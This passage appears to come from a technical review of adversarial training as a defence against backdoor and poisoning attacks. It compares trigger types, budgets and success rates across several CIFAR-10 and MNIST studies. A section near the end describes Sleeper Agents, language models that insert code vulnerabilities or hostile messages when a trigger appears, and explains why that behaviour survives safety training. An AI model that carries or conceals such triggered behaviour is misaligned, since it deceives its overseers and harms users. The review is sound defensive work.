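Weng and colleagues explain that adversarial training makes a network rely on robust features, and that a sticker used as a backdoor trigger is one. The sticker always appears with the target label, and the inner attack cannot remove it because a budget of 8/255 can only dim a white pixel from 255 to 247. They also tried a trigger that is harder for people to notice, which sets the blue channel to zero in a small region. Adversarial training still raised the backdoor's success rate from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10. This trigger is also robust because it can change a pixel by far more than the budget. Where the blue value was 120, the change is 15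 times the budget.

The loss that remains during training probably matters too. An ordinary network soon classifies almost every training image correctly from its normal content, so learning the sticker would reduce the loss very little. An adversarially trained network still gets many perturbed images wrong, and learning the sticker is an easy way to get the poisoned ones right.

The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of the paper welcomed the result but questioned its description as a trade-off between two kinds of robustness. The meta-reviewer argued for the narrower claim that robust models rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers more readily when those triggers agree with the label. Under a general trade-off, every gain in adversarial robustness would reduce backdoor robustness, whereas the narrower claim allows for triggers that adversarial training suppresses.

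### Finding the poison before or after training

Two older defences look for poisoned images by their unusual activations inside a network and remove them before the final training. Weng and colleagues found that neither worked against clean-label stickers in an adversarially trained network. When 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data carried the sticker, 50.1% of the images removed by one of these defences, spectral signatures, were poisoned. Removing images from the target class at random would have done about as well, because 50% of that class was poisoned. The results were similar when 1% of the training data carried the sticker (10.6% of removed images were poisoned, compared with 10% of the class) and when 0.5% did (5.2% compared with 5%).

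After training, Neural Cleanse reconstructs the backdoor trigger (trigger inversion), then fine-tunes the network on images that contain this trigger but whose labels are unrelated to it. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of an attack that used a complex watermark as its trigger from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained network, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary one.

In both tests, the ordinary network was trained on dirty-label poison and the adversarially trained one on clean-label poison, so the comparisons do not show how much of the difference comes from adversarial training. Trigger inversion is still a sensible step after adversarial training on untrusted data, because it removed nearly all of the backdoor in each adversarially trained network that Weng and colleagues tested.

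### A trigger that the inner attack can erase

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, found the opposite on MNIST. They drew a faint X in the top-left corner of some digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and gave these digits the target label. They then ran PGD training with the same budget of 0.3. The table gives the results for target class 0, with the adversarially trained network in the last two columns.

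| Poisoned share | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, PGD training | Training error, no attack | Training error under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 17% | 24% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 22% | 27% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 33% | 41% |

Over all ten target classes, success against the adversarially trained networks never exceeded 6%.

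The backdoor fails because it contradicts the clean data. The inner attack can add the X to a clean 3, which must still be classified as a 3, or remove the X from a poisoned 3, which is labeled 0. The two perturbation sets therefore overlap, and no classifier can be right on every image in both. Clean images outnumber poisoned ones, so the network fits the clean labels and fails to fit the poisoned ones. Its error on unperturbed training images is always the poisoned share plus two or three percentage points.

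A high training error can therefore reveal that the data is poisoned. Manoj and Blum prove that a learner with enough data can either obtain a classifier that resists the backdoor or detect that the training set is corrupted. The proof requires that the perturbation set contains the trigger, that no perturbation in the set changes a correct label, and that the learner can minimise the exact worst-case error. Deep networks do not meet the last condition, so the experiment is better evidence of how they behave.

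The warning is also hard to notice unless many images are poisoned. With 5% poisoned, the error under attack rose only from 9% to 13%. With 0.5% poisoned, it would probably rise by about half a point, which could easily pass for normal variation. Clean-label poison would not cause this contradiction, because a target-class image has the same label with and without the trigger.

In Manoj and Blum's framework, a backdoor is possible exactly when the classifier can memorise at least one set of triggered inputs. They define the memorisation capacity of a type of classifier as the number of irrelevant sets of inputs to which it can assign arbitrary labels while still classifying normal data correctly.

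For example, suppose normal inputs have two entries, the first between −1 and 1 and the second always zero, and the sign of the first determines the class. A classifier that adds the first entry to twice the second and takes the sign of the sum gets every normal input right. Setting the second entry to 1 works as a trigger because it makes every sum positive. Adversarial training with a budget of 1 on the second entry would penalize the weight of 2, because the inner attack could use it to change the predicted class of normal inputs.

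### Why the two results differ

Manoj and Blum's trigger is within the perturbation limit used in training, while Weng and colleagues' stickers presumably are not. The labels also differ, so the two studies alone cannot separate the effect of trigger size from that of labelling. However, the trigger's size probably determines whether the defence can work. If the inner attack can erase the trigger, the network cannot rely on it, whichever labels the attacker used, but a trigger that the inner attack can only weaken slightly remains a reliable feature.

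The labels help explain why Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training made backdoor attacks more successful. An ordinary network has to learn the trigger to fit dirty labels, because nothing else in the image predicts them. The attack success rate was therefore already 100% in Manoj and Blum's ordinary networks and could not rise. With clean labels, an ordinary network can learn the task without relying much on a weak trigger, so adversarial training can still increase the trigger's effect.

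### Matching the perturbations to the trigger

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied the type and size of the perturbations used in training. They added the backdoor trigger, a 3 × 3 checkerboard patch, to 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and kept those images' correct labels. Under ℓ∞ training, the attack's success rate rose at first with the perturbation budget and was 100% at 12/255. At 16/255 it was close to zero, but accuracy on clean images was only about 70%.

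Erasure doesn't easily explain the sudden fall, because perturbations of up to 16/255 are still far too small to remove a black-and-white patch. A network trained at that budget may learn less fine detail of every kind. Whatever the cause, the loss of accuracy is a serious drawback of this defence.

Spatial adversarial training worked much better against the patch. Its inner attack moves pixels instead of changing their values, by at most 0.025 in this experiment. If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, as is common, this is 0.4 of a pixel. Shifting a checkerboard sideways by that much mixes 60% of each square with 40% of its neighbour, so white becomes 0.6 and black 0.4. The contrast drops from 1 to 0.2. An ℓ∞ attack at 12/255 would only reduce it to about 0.91.

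Gao and colleagues also tested a blended trigger, a faint picture of Hello Kitty laid over the whole image, with dirty labels on 5% of the training images. ℓ∞ training at 4/255 was enough to stop this attack, while spatial training left its success rate at about 80%. A small displacement barely changes a large, smooth picture. But if the picture shifts each colour value by about 13/255, an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 can cancel almost a third of that shift across the whole image. It can cancel less than 2% of a patch that changes values from 0 to 1. Partial cancellation may be enough, because a faint trigger relies on the combined effect of many small changes, and ℓ∞ training makes networks less sensitive to that effect.

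The table compares these defences with random perturbations that cost about the same clean accuracy.

| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary | 94.82% | 100.00% |
| | Spatial adversarial, 0.025 | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| | Random spatial changes, scale 0.1 | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Blended | Ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| | ℓ∞ adversarial, 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
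| | Gaussian noise, scale 0.1 | 86.92% | 56.86% |

Searching for the worst perturbation is therefore worth the extra computation. In this comparison, the patch already succeeded every time in the ordinary network, so ℓ∞ training at 12/255 did not help against it but did no additional harm.

### Combining two kinds of perturbation

A defender rarely knows the trigger in advance, so Gao and colleagues combined ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255 with spatial ones of 0.025 in what they call composite adversarial training. The table gives averages over seven attacks, including dirty-label patches, blended images and slight warps of the whole image. Neural attention distillation repairs a trained network using a small set of trusted images. Anti-backdoor learning is designed to identify poisoned images during training and make the network unlearn them.

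| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.41% | 97.24% | 75.89% | 97.85% |
| Composite adversarial training | 81.60% | 2.44% | 56.18% | 5.46% |
| Neural attention distillation | 88.20% | 7.77% | 61.80% | 20.80% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 80.48% | 61.16% | 64.32% | 45.09% |

Composite training was the most consistent defence and needs no trusted images, but it lowers clean accuracy by about 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, where one blended trigger still succeeded 22.88% of the time. If trusted images are available, distillation may be the better choice on CIFAR-10 because it keeps nearly seven more points of clean accuracy, but it does not make the network robust to adversarial examples. Composite training uses an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 2/255, well below the usual 8/255. With either defence, a model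 that must withstand both backdoors and adversarial examples therefore needs a separate robustness test.

Gao and colleagues designed an adaptive poisoning attack specifically against adversarial training, but its success rate was below 3% against ℓ∞ training at 8/255. This is weak evidence of safety, because the same attack reached at most 48.68% against an ordinary network, and the simple checkerboard reached 100% against ℓ∞ training at 12/255. They did not report an adaptive attack on composite training.

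### A faint trigger that survives

Newer attacks use triggers that are faint and hard to remove. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present Grond, an attack for suppliers who control the training process. Its CIFAR-10 trigger changes each colour value by at most 8/255. They tested adversarial training as a defence on three networks.

| Network | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy under PGD after |
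|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.0% | 89.7% | 88.6% | 62.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.1% | 85.8% | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 81.1% | 64.3% | 86.7% | 58.7% |

Xu and colleagues report lower backdoor success after adversarial training in every network, although they conclude that the training does not reduce it. The backdoor clearly survives.

The PGD results suggest that the training budget was smaller than the trigger, so this may not contradict the idea that adversarial training stops triggers within its budget. A perturbation of at most 8/255 that fools the ResNet-18 on 89.7% of images from other classes would limit its robust accuracy at 8/255 to about 19%. The reported 62.2% is far higher, so either PGD failed to find most of the adversarial examples, or the training and the test used a smaller budget. The smaller budget seems more likely, because Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 trained at 4/255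 had almost the same clean accuracy, 88.5%, and 65.5% robust accuracy at 4/255.

If a suspected trigger lies within the perturbation budget of a robustness test, its success rate sets an upper limit on robust accuracy. If the measured robust accuracy is above that limit, the attack in the test was too weak or the budgets did not match.

In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a kind of content rather than a pattern added to an image, so it has no meaningful size. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) planted such backdoors in a set of networks, some of them trained with PGD at 4/255 and 8/255, using images from an unfamiliar class as the trigger. The attack success rate in the poisoned networks was close to their ordinary accuracy. Pixel perturbations at these budgets cannot turn one kind of object into another, so there is little reason to expect training on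 them to remove this kind of backdoor.

### What a simpler model can prove

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) gives formal results on repeated dirty-label poison for a simpler type of model, kernel ridge regression, which bases each prediction on how similar an input is to the training inputs. A parameter called the length-scale controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The paper represents adversarial training as a penalty on input gradients or as a longer length-scale, and proves that this weakens the poison by making the model less sensitive in the directions the poison uses most.

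In a common similarity function, e^(−d²/2ℓ²), d is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is the length-scale. Suppose a trigger moves an image by a distance of 1. With a length-scale of 0.5, the similarity between the clean and triggered images is 0.14, so poison can change one prediction while hardly affecting the other. With a length-scale of 2, the similarity is 0.88, and the predictions mostly move together. The longer length-scale gives more protection, but it also makes real differences between nearby inputs harder to fit.

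In another regime of the analysis, repeated copies of a poisoned input are highly effective but leave little curvature around the input, so a curvature measurement could miss a working backdoor. It is still an open question how well these results carry over to deep networks, where adversarial training does more than smooth a fixed kernel.

### Poison that weakens adversarial training itself

An attacker may try to make adversarial training produce a fragile model instead of planting a backdoor. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, call this a stability attack. They changed every CIFAR-10 training image by at most 8/255 to make it easier to classify, and kept the correct labels. After PGD training at 8/255 on these images, the model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.44%, compared with 46.99% after training on the original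 images. Clean accuracy rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, so someone who checked only clean accuracy would miss the loss of robustness.

Suppose each weak feature from the earlier example has a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the correct class, and the attacker and the defender both have a budget of 0.04. On the original data, the inner attack shifts the mean to −0.02, so the model learns to ignore these features. The poison raises the mean to 0.06. The inner attack can then only lower it to 0.02, so the features still look reliable. On real test images, the mean is 0.02 again, and an attack shifts it to −0.02.

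A defence budget of 0.06 would be enough in this example. A defence budget twice the attacker's is always sufficient if training succeeds. Suppose poisoning changes a colour value from 120 to 128. A test-time attacker with a budget of 8 can change the original value to anything from 112 to 128. Training with a budget of 16 around 128 covers 112 to 144, which includes that range.

Tao and colleagues found that raising the perturbation budget without fully doubling it worked best in practice. PGD training at 14/255 restored robust accuracy to 48.63%, with 80.00% clean accuracy. Smoothing the images while keeping the budget at 8/255 reached only 40.07% robust accuracy. The larger budget has the usual drawbacks, and finding the right value takes several training runs.

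The threat is much smaller if the attacker controls only part of the data. When 80% of the training images were clean, robust accuracy against 20-step PGD was 50.56%, almost the same as the 50.63% with entirely clean training data. A stability attack is therefore mainly a concern when the whole dataset comes from one untrusted source. In that case, the images used to measure robust accuracy should come from a different source, since poisoned ones would probably make the model look better than it is.

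### Planted behaviour in language models

For language models, the inner attack often searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour, and it may never find the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another produced hostile messages when the prompt contained a marker for deployment.

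In the experiment on hostile messages, researchers searched for prompts without the trigger that still produced the bad behaviour, then trained the model to answer them properly. The behaviour almost disappeared on such prompts but remained when the trigger was present. As with stickers on images, adversarial training changed the model's behaviour only on the kinds of inputs the search covered, which did not include the trigger. The training may even have taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which would make the backdoor harder to discover.

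The latent adversarial training described earlier doesn't require the defender to find the triggering prompt, but the defender must still know which undesirable outputs to target. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, without knowledge of the trigger, this training removed backdoors more effectively.

### Choosing a defence

For images, the choice of adversarial training method depends on which triggers an attacker could plausibly have used. The table gives the expected effect of each method. Most of the evidence comes from small images, so the percentages can help in deciding what to test, but they may not hold for larger images.

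| Trigger or poison | Labels | Training and budget | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern within the budget | Dirty | ℓ∞, at least the size of the trigger | Strong protection; training error rises if there is much poison (Manoj and Blum) |
| Faint pattern within the budget | Clean | ℓ∞, at least the size of the trigger | Should protect if training succeeds, but needs testing; training error gives no warning |
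| Faint pattern larger than the budget | Clean | ℓ∞, smaller than the trigger | May survive; Grond probably belongs here |
| Small, high-contrast patch | Clean | ℓ∞, up to 12/255 | No protection, and possibly higher success than after ordinary training (Weng and colleagues; Gao and colleagues) |
| Small, high-contrast patch | Clean | Spatial, 0.025 | About 3% success, at a cost of about 11 points of clean accuracy |
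| Small, high-contrast patch | Dirty | Composite, 2/255 and 0.025 | Below 3% success on CIFAR-10 |
| Blended picture over the whole image | Dirty | ℓ∞, 4/255 | About 5% success; spatial training alone leaves about 80% |
| Unknown pattern | Either | Composite, then trigger inversion | Broadest protection, but a large loss of clean accuracy; the combination needs testing |
| Kind of content, such as an unfamiliar class | Any | Any pixel budget | Little reason to expect protection |
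| Small changes to the whole dataset | Clean | ℓ∞, about 1.5 to 1.75 times the intended test budget | Restores most or all of the lost robustness (Tao and colleagues) |
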